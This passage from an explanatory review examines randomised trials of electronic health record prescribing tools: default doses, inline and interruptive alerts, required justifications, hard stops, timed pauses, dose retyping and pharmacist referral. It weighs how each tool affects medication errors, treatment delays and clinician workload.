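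None of these trials tested whether a default prevents a dangerous dose. The number of tablets determines how long the supply lasts, and a patient who runs out can ask for more, whereas a wrong dose acts as soon as the patient takes it. The range of acceptable quantities is also wide, so a default can change the average without making any single prescription wrong, while the acceptable range for a child's antibiotic dose may be narrow. The trials also measured deliberate choices, but the prescriber in the invented case knew that the child needed 100 mg and ordered 2,000 mg by accident. A correct prefilled dose might prevent such a slip by leaving nothing to type, but a trial would need an enormous number of orders to show this because such slips are rare.

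### A painkiller ticked in advance

Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic health record intervention to increase use of NSAIDs as analgesia*, tested a default that added a whole order. Three hospitals run by UCSF hoped that using more NSAIDs, which are painkillers such as ibuprofen, would reduce the need for opioids. More than 1,000 clinicians took part. Half, chosen at random, saw an NSAID already ticked whenever they admitted a patient. The others had to tick one themselves or record why the patient shouldn't have it.

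By the end of the first full day, clinicians had ordered an NSAID in 43% of admissions with the ticked box and 36% without it. The difference in the proportion of patients who received one was smaller (34% versus 30%). The default did not achieve its purpose, as opioid use did not fall and pain scores were slightly higher in the group with the ticked box.

NSAIDs can harm people with kidney disease or a history of stomach bleeding, and about a quarter of the patients had a recorded reason to avoid them. Both versions of the screen listed such reasons directly below the order. The published counts let readers calculate how the ticked box affected patients with and without such a reason.

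| Patients | NSAID ordered, box not ticked | NSAID ordered, box ticked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded reason to avoid NSAIDs | 1,372 of 3,183 (43%) | 1,910 of 3,875 (49%) | 6 points |
| Recorded reason to avoid NSAIDs | 214 of 1,191 (18%) | 335 of 1,346 (25%) | 7 points |

Clinicians clearly knew the difference between the two groups, since they ordered far fewer NSAIDs for patients with bad kidneys. But the ticked box raised orders by about the same amount in both groups, despite the list of warnings below the order. It seems to have influenced clinicians who weren't thinking about whether to order an NSAID, and they were no more likely to think about it when the patient had bad kidneys.

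Bongiovanni and colleagues found similar rates of death, kidney injury and stomach or bowel bleeding in the two groups. This is only partly reassuring, because the ticked box led to a risky order in about 1.5% more admissions, too few to change the overall rates much. After the trial, the hospitals changed the software so that the box stays empty when the record shows a reason to avoid the drug.

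### Defaults inside an alert

An alert can also contain a default. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied such an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, during a randomised trial at 15 primary care clinics. The alert used hand-written rules and addressed undertreatment, not a mistaken dose. It appeared when the doctor opened the patient's record, with an order already ticked, such as 5 mg of lisinopril or 50 mg of losartan. Clicking "accept" put the order in a basket, but the doctor still had to sign it.

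Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6% to the next visit. Even when they put an order in the basket, they often left it unsigned. They signed 33% to 39% of orders to start one of the two main types of drug, but only 12% to 14% of orders to change the dose of a drug the patient was already taking. Doctors gave a different dose as the reason for just 11 overrides. Far more often, they wanted to measure the blood pressure again, review the record or talk to the patient, which is reasonable before an appointment has started.

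The alert still changed treatment. Patients whose doctors saw it received the recommended kind of care 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% for other doctors' patients, and their blood pressure fell more. Many doctors evidently took the suggestion but ordered the treatment later by another route, so counting only the orders signed in the alert would badly underestimate its effect. The result also suggests that the alert worked more by reminding doctors than by ticking the box for them, because the second step gave them a chance to drop an order they had accepted too quickly.

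That second step failed in at least four cases. One patient found losartan 50 mg on a list of current medicines and told the doctor, who agreed that ordering it had probably been a misunderstanding. Samal and colleagues found these cases by looking at orders cancelled with "error" as the reason, so they would have missed any mistake that nobody noticed.

Catherine Sarkisian and colleagues at UCLA Health tested an alert that warned doctors about the risk of death when people with dementia take antipsychotics. If the doctor went ahead, the software preselected a lower dose and a shorter course. CTSA CCOS's *Can Digital Alerts Curb Antipsychotic Prescribing in Dementia Care?*, a news report from an American research-support network, reports that the alert did not significantly reduce prescribing overall, though it had more effect on doctors who prescribed these drugs heavily. The trial had 146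 clinicians and 139 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also can't separate the effect of the default from that of the warning, and its main measure was days' supply of pills, not dose.

The number of suggestions in an alert may matter too. Gemma Altinger and colleagues gave 402 American primary care doctors written cases about one patient with hip arthritis awaiting referral to a surgeon and another with back pain asking for more opioids. According to Medical Economics' *‘Choice overload’ may not apply to physicians, new study suggests* (2025), 44% of doctors switched to an alternative when the screen offered one suitable NSAID, and 62% when it offered two, three or four. Offering more than two made no further difference, and the effect was much stronger in the opioid case. An influential 1995 study had found that extra options made doctors more likely to keep their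 original plan.

Part of the increase may have occurred simply because a doctor who dislikes one drug may accept another. The doctors were also answering questions about imaginary patients, with no real patients waiting. The researchers chose alternatives that were about equally good, which is often impossible for a dose. If a child needs 100 mg, adding 150 mg to the alert gives the prescriber a wrong dose to choose. A more useful second option might be "check the recorded weight" or "ask the pharmacist", but Altinger and colleagues didn't test options like these.

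### When the default is wrong for the patient

The ticked NSAID box changed the same share of orders whether or not it suited the patient. A default like this reduces the number of wrong orders only if it is right for a larger share of patients than the prescribers' own choices would have been.

Whether a default passes this test depends on how well doctors were already prescribing. In the 2007 trial, doctors without guidance chose the recommended dose for older patients only 24% of the time, so a sensible default could improve many orders even if doctors had good reasons for many of the other doses. But if prescribers get 990 of every 1,000 doses right, as in the earlier table of alert accuracy, the default has to be right for more than 99% of patients, and very few fixed doses are. This could be why the successful dose studies mostly involved older patients and drugs that doctors routinely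 ordered at too high a dose.

A low default can do harm that is harder to see than the overdose caused by a high default in the phenytoin case. Relative to its effect on patients who received weaker opioids, the 10-tablet default in the Bronx trial raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points and emergency department visits by 1.7 points among patients who received the strongest class. It also raised the total amount of opioid they received over 30 days, relative to the same group. Bachhuber and colleagues suggest that some of these patients came back because their pain was undertreated. The trial's main results did not show this pattern. It came from one of several exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance, but the explanation is plausible.

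One default of 10 tablets, used for every opioid and every kind of pain, was based on clinical judgement and earlier studies. Michigan Medicine set its default of 12 doses after tonsil removal more precisely, using the number of doses earlier patients had taken, as Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022) describe in *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*. This default applied to one operation and to patients in a narrow age range, so it had a better chance of suiting most of them.

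Hospitals can also base a default on the patient's record, as the UCSF hospitals now do with the NSAID box and Duke does with its dosing rules for children. Both approaches leave the decision to the clinician in cases where a default is most likely to be wrong, but they still depend on an accurate record.

None of these studies measured the effect of a default dose on prescribing for children, whose doses vary most from patient to patient. The system described in *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system* is more cautious. When a doctor enters a drug's name, a box in the corner of the screen shows the usual dose, frequency and route, but the doctor still has to type the order. After the hospital introduced the system, the rate of one category of serious alerts fell by about 0.19 percentage points a quarter. The system also intercepts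 orders, so the box may account for little of the decline.

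## Trials of forced responses, written reasons and hard stops

A default has the most influence on a clinician who does nothing. A forced response requires the clinician to act before a flagged order can go ahead, such as by explaining the order or phoning a pharmacist. Researchers have tested forced responses in randomised trials, along with warnings that require no response. The alerts in these trials all used hand-written rules, not machine-learned models. Most concerned drug interactions or drugs the patient may not need, so the results don't apply directly to alerts about wrong doses.

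### Warnings that doctors can ignore

HealthPlix, which runs the largest electronic records system for doctors in India, tested a passive alert for drug interactions in 2022. *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar, 2026) reports the results. (Majumdar works for HealthPlix.) When a doctor added a drug that had a potentially life-threatening interaction with one already on the prescription, the earlier drug turned light red and a warning sign appeared beside the new one. A line at the bottom of the screen named the two ingredients. The doctor could carry on without clicking anything. After a small pilot, HealthPlix added a note that the warnings wouldn't appear on the printed prescription, so that doctors wouldn't respond out of fear that patients would see them.

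The company randomly chose 473 doctors to get the warnings, while 1,228 others continued without them for a month. All worked alone in their clinics. Shao and colleagues compared how much each group's prescribing changed, using 2.81 million prescriptions from the three months before the warnings began and the month after. Doctors in the warning group had been prescribing an average of 2.16 major interactions a day, among about 17 patients. The warnings cut that by 0.186 a day, or 8.6%, relative to the other doctors, which is about one interaction per doctor every five working days. Doctors prescribed as many medicines as before, so they seem to have chosen safer combinations.

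The other doctors saw no warning, so the experiment can't show that inline warnings work better than pop-ups. Shao and colleagues criticise pop-ups because clinicians override up to 95% of them. But pop-ups that clinicians override 90% of the time still remove 10% of the interactions, slightly more than these warnings did. The better argument for the inline warning is that doctors who had it took no longer over each prescription and saw at least as many patients.

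The experiment also provides evidence on the overload explanation of alert fatigue, under which doctors should respond worse to warnings on busy days. Shao and colleagues compared each doctor's busier and quieter days and found no clear difference in how well the warnings worked. This comparison tests the explanation more directly than the yearly patient numbers that Ancker and colleagues used. However, a busy day may matter less for a warning that needs no answer than for one that interrupts.

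Shao and colleagues estimate that the warnings could save about 134 lives a year across India. They assume that doctors across the country would respond as these did and that deaths would fall in proportion to interactions, but the experiment tested neither assumption. The study's only measure of patients' health was the number who came back within seven days, which did not clearly change.

### Correcting a prescription or learning from it

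Doctors could have reduced interactions by correcting prescriptions after a warning or by learning which combinations to avoid. Learning would be more valuable because it might outlast the warnings. To test for learning, Shao and colleagues excluded every corrected prescription and compared the rest with all prescriptions by doctors who had no warnings. The warning group still had 0.222 fewer interactions a day. Most of the drop was in combinations that the same doctor had prescribed before, and a small part was in new ones. Shao and colleagues conclude that doctors had learned from the warnings and could apply the lesson to unfamiliar drugs.

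The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because it removes prescriptions from only one group. Suppose doctors in each group write 100 prescriptions, 10 of which contain an interaction, and nobody learns anything. The doctors with warnings correct two. Removing those two leaves 98 prescriptions with 8 interactions, compared with 100 prescriptions with 10 interactions in the other group. The doctors with warnings appear to have learned to avoid two interactions, but they only corrected them.

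The results also show signs of this problem. Shao and colleagues call 0.222 a conservative estimate of learning, but it is larger than the 0.186 that learning and correction achieved together.

Another of their measures avoids the problem by counting only prescriptions that never contained an interaction, where doctors had nothing to correct. The warning group wrote 0.493 more of these a day, but its doctors also saw 0.482 more patients a day, which could account for nearly all of the increase. The overall effect also didn't grow over the month, as it should have if doctors had kept correcting the same share of interactions while also writing fewer prescriptions that contained them.

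A better test would turn the warnings off for some doctors and check whether drug interactions returned. HealthPlix instead gave the warnings to every doctor when the month ended. Interactions stayed lower in the original warning group for eleven weeks after the launch, but those doctors were still seeing the warnings.

### Reminders to stop a risky drug

A message can also prompt a doctor to reconsider a drug the patient already takes. Lauffenburger, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults*, tested such messages with 201 primary care doctors at an academic centre in Massachusetts. Their 1,146 patients were 65 or older and had recently received either a large supply of sedatives, such as benzodiazepines, or at least two anticholinergic drugs, a group that includes some older allergy and bladder medicines. These drugs are associated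 with falls, declining mental function and hospital stays, according to *Study Finds Simple EHR Alerts Help Doctors Safely Reduce Risky Medications*, an announcement from Hebrew SeniorLife, one investigator's institution.

The researchers randomly divided the doctors into three groups. The "precommitment" group received a message at the patient's first visit asking them to start a conversation about stopping the drug, and another at the second visit encouraging them to stop it. The theory was that doctors who have begun such a conversation are more likely to follow through. The "boostering" group received a message at the first visit encouraging them to stop the drug, and a reminder in their electronic inbox four weeks later. The third group received no messages.

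Doctors stopped or tapered at least one of the drugs for 36.8% of patients in the precommitment group and 34.3% in the boostering group, compared with 26.8% in usual care. The messages led to a change for roughly one extra patient in every 10 to 15. The two groups' results were too similar to show whether precommitment matters or whether any two reminders would have worked as well.

The evidence on safety is less clear than the announcement suggests. The hospital's reporting system recorded no serious adverse events, but about 14 patients in the boostering group died, compared with about 7 in usual care. Chance could explain the difference, and the death rate in the precommitment group was slightly lower than in usual care. Longer follow-up of these patients is still worthwhile because stopping benzodiazepines too quickly can cause seizures.

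Other attempts to discourage a treatment or test have had mixed results. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review of primary care research, found that only 12 of 28 studies of alerts meant to stop a practice had clearly favourable results. The Massachusetts messages had the advantage of appearing during a visit, when the doctor could discuss the drug with the patient, and of appearing again later if nothing had happened. A dose alert can't wait for the next visit, because the patient may take the first dose within the hour.

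### A required reason that changed nothing

In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) compared an alert that clinicians could ignore with one they had to answer, which the Indian experiment did not do. The trial ran from August 2006 to December 2007 and included 1,963 hospital clinicians. The alerts warned them about giving the blood thinner warfarin with an NSAID, since both drugs can cause bleeding. The control group saw the software vendor's passive alert, while the other group saw a new alert that required a reason for going ahead. According to the registry entry in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the researchers expected the pause to make clinicians significantly less likely to prescribe the combination.

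Requiring a response made no detectable difference. Clinicians gave up the order that had triggered the alert in 25% of 464 cases when they had to respond and in 28% of 560 cases when they didn't. The margin of error allows for a benefit of about 8 percentage points or a somewhat larger harm, but a big improvement is unlikely.

This fits the earlier estimate that requiring a reason gives clinicians almost no incentive to read alerts when most are false. The trial also suggests that replacing passive alerts with soft stops may add work without changing many orders in a hospital where clinicians ignore the passive alerts.

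The alert may also have taught some clinicians to avoid the combination, but these percentages would not show that benefit because Strom and colleagues measured only responses to alerts that fired. Clinicians who learned this would have triggered fewer alerts. The required-response group did trigger fewer, but possibly for other reasons, such as having fewer patients on warfarin.

### A written reason that colleagues can read

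Requiring a reason had more effect in Meeker and colleagues' trial of antibiotic prescribing, published in 2016. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu, which antibiotics rarely or never help. In some practices, a doctor who did so had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. If the doctor left the box empty, the record showed "no justification given". The researchers called this "accountable justification".

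According to CIDRAP's news report *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, the trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Besides accountable justification, the researchers tested an alert that suggested other treatments, and monthly emails that compared each doctor's unnecessary prescribing with that of the best performers. Each practice got one or more of the three measures, or none, for 18 months. Unnecessary prescribing fell in every group, by 11 percentage points in the control practices and about 7 points more with accountable justification. It also fell more with the emails than in the control practices, but the suggested alternatives had no clear advantage over the control.

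Social accountability explains better than effort why this requirement worked and the one for warfarin and NSAIDs didn't, since typing a reason takes about the same effort whether or not anyone will read it. People who expect to explain a decision to others tend to choose something they can defend, and a doctor would struggle to defend antibiotics for a cold. The Riyadh doctors who typed "CCCC" to get past their alerts might also have hesitated if they had known that the next doctor to open the record would see it.

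But the two trials also differed in their clinicians and settings. The antibiotic clinicians were volunteers who had received education about the guidelines, and they worked in outpatient practices, where a patient with a cold can safely go home without a prescription. A hospital doctor treating someone in pain may have a real reason to give an NSAID despite the warfarin. Meeker and colleagues did not compare the same written reason when visible and when hidden, so accountability is a plausible but unproven explanation.

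The researchers then did what HealthPlix had not done and turned the measures off. They followed prescribing for another year.

| Group | Unnecessary prescribing when the measures ended | One year later | Gap from control when the measures ended | Gap one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | | |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
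| Monthly comparison emails | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

Many practices had received more than one measure, so the gap for each measure partly reflects the effects of the others. This is why suggested alternatives look better here than in the adjusted results. Even so, the accountable justification group lost most of its advantage within a year. About two-thirds of that loss came from doctors in the group prescribing more, and the rest came from control practices continuing to improve.

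Doctors seem to have responded more to the prompt than to any change in their view of antibiotics. A year later, only the group that received the emails was still doing significantly better than the control group. The researchers suggest that doctors quickly notice when a prompt stops appearing, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how doctors saw themselves. Debra Goff, an antibiotic specialist who was not involved, told CIDRAP that doctors are competitive and that "public shaming works".

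A hospital could also use accountability to colleagues in its dose alerts, but it should expect to keep the requirement in place for as long as it wants the effect. Clinicians in the trial faced the requirement only for a few diagnoses. If they had to explain their response to every dose alert publicly, the records would fill with justifications for correct doses, and colleagues would probably stop reading them.

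### An alert that blocked the order

*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) describes a trial of a much more demanding alert at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals during part of the same period. The alert targeted clinicians who ordered warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose. The combination can cause severe bleeding, and Strom told Penn Medicine that it was one of the "very, very few" drug interactions shown to matter.

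HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes the alert as a pop-up message that the software could not process the order. The clinician could get past it only by phoning a pharmacist or by recording that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop". Clinicians in the control group could place the order, and a pharmacist then phoned to recommend against the combination, as was already normal practice.

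With the nearly hard stop, clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The clinicians in both of Strom's trials worked in the same university's health system at about the same time, so the contrast with the NSAID alert is probably due more to differences between the alerts and drugs than to differences between the clinicians.

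But the researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, whether the clinician chose a safer antibiotic or was called away and forgot the order. A response would also count as desired if the patient needed both drugs and received the second one an hour late. In the control group, a clinician who cancelled the order after a pharmacist phoned half an hour later may not have counted. The true difference in good decisions could therefore be smaller than the reported difference.

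The researchers found that four patients who needed a drug immediately had not received it in time, two of them waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought the clinicians had probably been distracted partway through the order and had never phoned the pharmacy. This is a particular danger of blocking an order, because the pharmacist may have nothing to review if the clinician abandons it. A pharmacist still sees an order placed by overriding a soft stop and may catch the problem.

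The exception for Pneumocystis may also have been too narrow. It covered patients who needed the antibiotic to prevent that infection, but those who needed it to treat an infection depended on the phone call. In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital pointed out that the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections. He thought that delaying it had put these patients at greater risk than combining it with warfarin would have.

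The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six of its planned seven months. The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that denying it to the control group would be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that the researchers monitored patients for harm. The trial's registry entry, as reproduced by MedPath, lists delayed antibiotics and accidentally stopped warfarin among the planned outcomes.

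### Weighing prevented bleeds against delayed treatment

At the control group's response rate, clinicians would have given the desired response to about 26 of the 194 alerts. They gave it to 111, so the nearly hard stop produced about 85 extra desired responses, or 21 for each delay. If a delay does as much harm as a serious bleed, the alert is worthwhile only when more than one in 21 of those 85 orders would have led to a serious bleed. If the risk were one in 100, the alert would have prevented about one bleed and caused four delays.

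Both sides of this calculation are uncertain. Penn Medicine said none of the four patients came to harm, so an average delay may be much less serious than an average bleed. But some of the 85 responses may have been forgotten orders rather than better decisions. Because there were only four delays, the figures are also compatible with anything from about one delay in 180 alerts to one in 19.

Instead of using this alert, a hospital can have a pharmacist phone when a clinician orders the combination, as both hospitals went back to doing. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs at the time of Penn Medicine's report, which Strom thought was sometimes right, for example for people with HIV. Phone calls changed far fewer orders than the alert did in the trial, but the patient could get the drug even if nobody remembered to call.

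Strom concluded that hospitals should reserve hard stops for orders that are never acceptable, such as prescribing a pregnant woman isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. This matches the Leapfrog Group's advice. The warfarin combination did not meet this standard because some patients needed both drugs.

A systematic review covered by the trade publication TechTarget found that hard stops did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them directly. Four studies is a small number, and comparisons that count changed orders favor hard stops because the clinician can't carry on without responding to the alert. The review also found that hard stops could delay care and lead clinicians to work around them. Clinicians accepted hard stops well in two of the reviewed studies, one of which attributed this to how rarely the alerts appeared.

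A workaround can be more dangerous than an override because it can leave a false entry in the patient's record, which can mislead the next dose check. In the Pennsylvania trial, a clinician could have falsely recorded that the patient needed protection against Pneumocystis. With a dose alert, a clinician could change the patient's recorded weight or the reason for treatment until the software accepted the order. *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), from the American medication-safety organisation ISMP, recommends involving doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to make workarounds less likely.

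### Applying the results to wrong doses

Some studies test dose alerts directly, but most measure whether the alerts work, not how much effort they should require from prescribers. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, including some of alerts for doses outside the usual range. Nearly all reported better prescribing, though publication bias may have inflated that share. The one study of doses for patients with poor kidney function had particularly convincing results for patients' health. The review also describes an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. More patients developed infections after it was introduced. Low default doses carry a similar risk of undertreatment.

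*System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a recent pilot trial of alerts about newer blood thinners, including alerts about doses that were wrong for the patient's kidney function. It reports that 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because the software had incomplete data. Only one prescriber asked to leave the trial. If most of the other alerts were right, adding friction to them would have wasted less of clinicians' time than adding it to typical dose alerts.

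Delays like those in the Pennsylvania trial should be less of a problem when the dose is wrong. Clinicians who got that trial's alert could not simply correct the order, unless another drug would do. A prescriber who has typed 2,000 mg for a child who needs 100 mg can enter the right dose, and a hard stop that accepts the corrected order delays treatment by only a few seconds. The patients at risk from delay are those who need an unusually high dose, because their prescribers have nothing to correct and must find someone to approve the order.

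The choice of limit therefore matters a lot. If a hospital turned the first check in the earlier table of alert accuracy into a hard stop, it would block 9 wrong doses and 99 correct ones per 1,000 orders. If blocked orders led to serious delays as often as in the Pennsylvania trial, about two of those 99 patients would get their drug dangerously late. With 99.5% specificity, the check would block only about 5 correct orders per 1,000 and cause one serious delay in roughly 10,000 orders. The Pennsylvania rate comes from one drug combination and may not hold for doses, but the number of correct orders blocked matters whatever the rate is.

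A limit set far above any dose a patient could need would block even fewer correct orders. If UCSF's software had blocked any single dose more than ten times the usual maximum, it would have stopped the 38½ pills without relying on a tired doctor or pharmacist to judge the alert. This limit would miss a doubled dose, so a hospital would still need a milder alert for smaller errors.

The result for accountable justification is harder to apply to dose alerts, because it concerned deliberate choices that doctors would have been embarrassed to defend. Some high doses are choices of this kind, such as a large dose of a sleeping pill for an 80-year-old. But a prescriber who has made a slip believes the dose is right. If the UCSF resident had been required to give a reason, she could truthfully have typed that the pharmacist had asked for 160 mg. Typing that would not have embarrassed her or made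 her recheck the unit.

The written reason could still have helped the next person who read it. The order came to more than 6,000 mg, and a pharmacist who saw "160 mg, as you asked" beside that total would have had a good chance of noticing the mismatch.

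## Delays, repeated entry and referral to a pharmacist

Until someone gives the drug, anyone who spots a wrong dose can still correct it. Software can help people catch the error in time by making the clinician pause for a few seconds, asking for a piece of information again, or sending the order to a second person. The first two methods take seconds but depend on the clinician noticing their own mistake. A second person can catch a dose that the prescriber believes is right, but may take minutes or days to respond.

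### Small delays and wrong-patient orders

The closest tests of small delays concern orders placed for the wrong patient, an easy mistake when a doctor has several charts open. The software in these tests couldn't detect which orders were mistaken, so it interrupted clinicians whenever they began ordering.

In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) first counted these errors by searching for orders that a clinician had cancelled within minutes and then placed for a different patient. When they asked clinicians about 223 of these events, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders.

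A trial randomly divided 4,028 clinicians into three groups. One group had to click to confirm the patient's identity before ordering, another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age, and the third ordered as usual. *Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) tested a timed delay in five emergency departments. A box identified the patient at the start of each ordering session, and the clinician had to wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity.

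| What the clinician had to do | Average time | Effect on wrong-patient orders |
|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm the patient | 0.5 seconds | Odds 16% lower than with no check |
| Type initials, sex and age | 6.6 seconds | Odds 40% lower than with no check |
| Wait 2.5 seconds, then confirm | 4.2 seconds | 30% fewer than before the change, and still 25% fewer two years later |

Half a second is barely enough time to read a patient's name and compare it with the intended one. In *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology*, clinicians took a median of 7 seconds to review an interrupting alert about a drug and the patient's genes, though the study recorded only 26 alerts. Typing the patient's details also takes about 7 seconds, and the clinician has to look for them. Adelman and colleagues changed both how long the clinician spent on the alert and what the clinician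 had to do, so their trial can't show which mattered more.

Green and colleagues' result has a similar problem. No group saw the box without the delay, so the box alone might have produced much of the improvement. Their study was also a before-and-after comparison, although the initial drop remained when they used hospital inpatients as a comparison group. The result after two years is encouraging, because clinicians could have learned to wait for the button to work without reading the box.

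Both studies counted only errors that a clinician noticed and corrected within minutes. The most dangerous wrong-patient orders are those that nobody notices, and a pause may prevent a larger or smaller share of them than of the errors the studies counted.

Green and colleagues calculated that the box took an hour and a half of doctors' time for each error it prevented, or nearly 1,300 boxes at 4.2 seconds each. A dose alert interrupts far fewer orders. The first check in the earlier table of alert accuracy produces 108 alerts per 1,000 orders, 9 of them correct. If a 4.2-second pause on each alert led prescribers to correct 30% of those 9 errors, the pauses would take less than three minutes per error corrected.

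That 30% may be too optimistic for doses. A doctor who has opened the wrong chart knows which patient they meant to treat, so they can notice that the name on the screen is wrong. The prescriber in the invented case believes the order is for 100 mg, so a pause will help only if the screen shows something that contradicts this, such as "2,000 mg for a 20 kg child". A countdown beside "dose outside recommended range" gives the prescriber time to think but no specific detail that would reveal the mistake.

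### Typing an unusual dose twice

At Duke, prescribers must enter an out-of-range dose for a child twice, and the order can't go forward until the two numbers match exactly. Ferranti and colleagues contrast this "active participation" with clicking "OK" and consider it a reasonable balance between preventing errors and avoiding annoyance.

Their preference for retyping the dose over writing a reason makes sense when a doctor has good grounds for a high dose but mistypes it. Suppose a doctor means to give a transplant patient 200 mg of a drug, twice the usual maximum, but types 2,000. The doctor can truthfully enter "transplant protocol" as the reason, and the tenfold error will go through. If the doctor has to retype the dose instead, they will probably type 200, and the mismatch will reveal the error.

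Retyping a dose works as a check only if the prescriber enters the dose they intended rather than copying the first entry. A hurried prescriber can copy the number from the screen, so the check should be stronger if the software hides it. Retyping also won't catch a dose that the prescriber has miscalculated.

Reports of harmful drug events fell after Duke introduced the new ordering system, from 3.8 to 2.2 per 1,000 patient days in the children's intensive care unit and from 1.6 to 0.9 in the newborn unit. But the retyping rule came in with automatic dose calculation, weight warnings and electronic ordering itself, so there is no way to tell how much the rule contributed. Staff also chose which events to report, and may have reported less readily while they were busy learning the new system.

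### An alert with a pharmacist-referral button

Retyping a dose does little to help a prescriber who doesn't know the right one. Researchers at the University of Michigan designed an alert for this situation. It covers apixaban and rivaroxaban, two newer blood thinners that patients often take for years. The right dose can depend on age, weight and kidney function. Too much can cause bleeding, and too little can leave the patient unprotected against a stroke.

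In the pilot trial, *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, the alert interrupted clinicians who tried to sign an outpatient prescription that didn't follow the drug's label. The software randomised each clinician at their first such prescription. All 134 clinicians saw the same clinical information, but half could also refer the prescription to the anticoagulation clinic, where a pharmacist would help. About 71% of the alerts concerned a dose that was too low, the kind of alert that MetroHealth turned off.

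Clinicians changed the prescription in 83 of 243 encounters, or 34.2%.

| Response | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Took the suggested order when the alert first appeared | 45 |
| Took it after more than one attempt | 8 |
| Cancelled, then wrote a new order within seven days | 24 |
| Cancelled, with no new order within seven days | 6 |
| Overrode the alert when it first appeared | 98 |
| Overrode it after more than one attempt | 62 |

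More than a third of the overrides (62) came from clinicians who had met the alert repeatedly while trying to place the order. The repetition added work without changing their decisions. The cancelled orders are a more serious concern. Four of the six patients whose orders were cancelled never got a replacement prescription, and someone who needs a blood thinner may be worse off with none than with a slightly wrong dose. Counting a cancelled order as a success can hide a patient who has gone without treatment, as in the trial that blocked warfarin orders.

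The pilot can't show whether the referral button helped. The researchers had not designed it to compare the two alerts, and it was far too small to do so. With about 120 encounters in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be around 12 percentage points, so even a useful improvement of 10 points could look like chance. The list of responses also has no category for referrals, so the results don't show how often anyone used the button.

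The full trial enrolled 306 participants, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementing Prescriber-Pharmacist Collaborative Care for Evidence-based Anticoagulant Use*. The investigators expected the referral option to lead to more changed prescriptions. Their comparison of the two alerts, *Use of Synchronous, Interruptive Electronic Health Record–Embedded Medication Alerts*, appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in 2026 and is the place to look for the option's measured effect.

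The trial's protocol, *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use*, lets the clinician refer a case immediately but gives the pharmacist up to three days to review it. That is reasonable for a tablet the patient will take for years. But a child on a ward may receive the first dose within half an hour, so a hospital would need someone available to answer referrals immediately.

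### Sending the warning to the pharmacist first

Another part of the Michigan trial tested who should receive the warning when an existing prescription becomes wrong, for example because the patient's kidneys have deteriorated. *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing* (Barnes, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checked outpatients' prescriptions for these blood thinners every morning. When it found a new problem, it sent either the prescriber or an anticoagulation pharmacist a message that didn't interrupt their work. The pharmacists couldn't prescribe, so they had to ask the prescriber to make any change.

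Within seven days, 26% of prescriptions had been changed when the message went to the prescriber, and 21% when it went to a pharmacist. The researchers had expected the pharmacists to get more prescriptions changed. The difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 14-point disadvantage for the pharmacists to a 5-point advantage. The typical change took two days in both groups.

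One explanation is that the groups did much the same thing. Michigan's prescribers were used to consulting these pharmacists, so a doctor who got the message may have asked a pharmacist anyway. The hospital had also been correcting such prescriptions for three years before the trial, and only about 2% of patients triggered a message. The remaining cases were probably harder than those a hospital would find when it first started looking.

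In 64% of cases, the patient's age, weight or kidney function was close to the cut-off for a different dose. Pharmacists' messages led to changes in 17% of these borderline cases and 28% of the clearer ones, whereas prescribers changed about the same share of both. Barnes and colleagues take this as a sign that pharmacists apply the guidelines with more judgement. This is plausible, since it makes little sense to change a dose every time someone's weight crosses a cut-off. But the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers assessed whether the changes were appropriate, not whether it was right to leave the other prescriptions unchanged.

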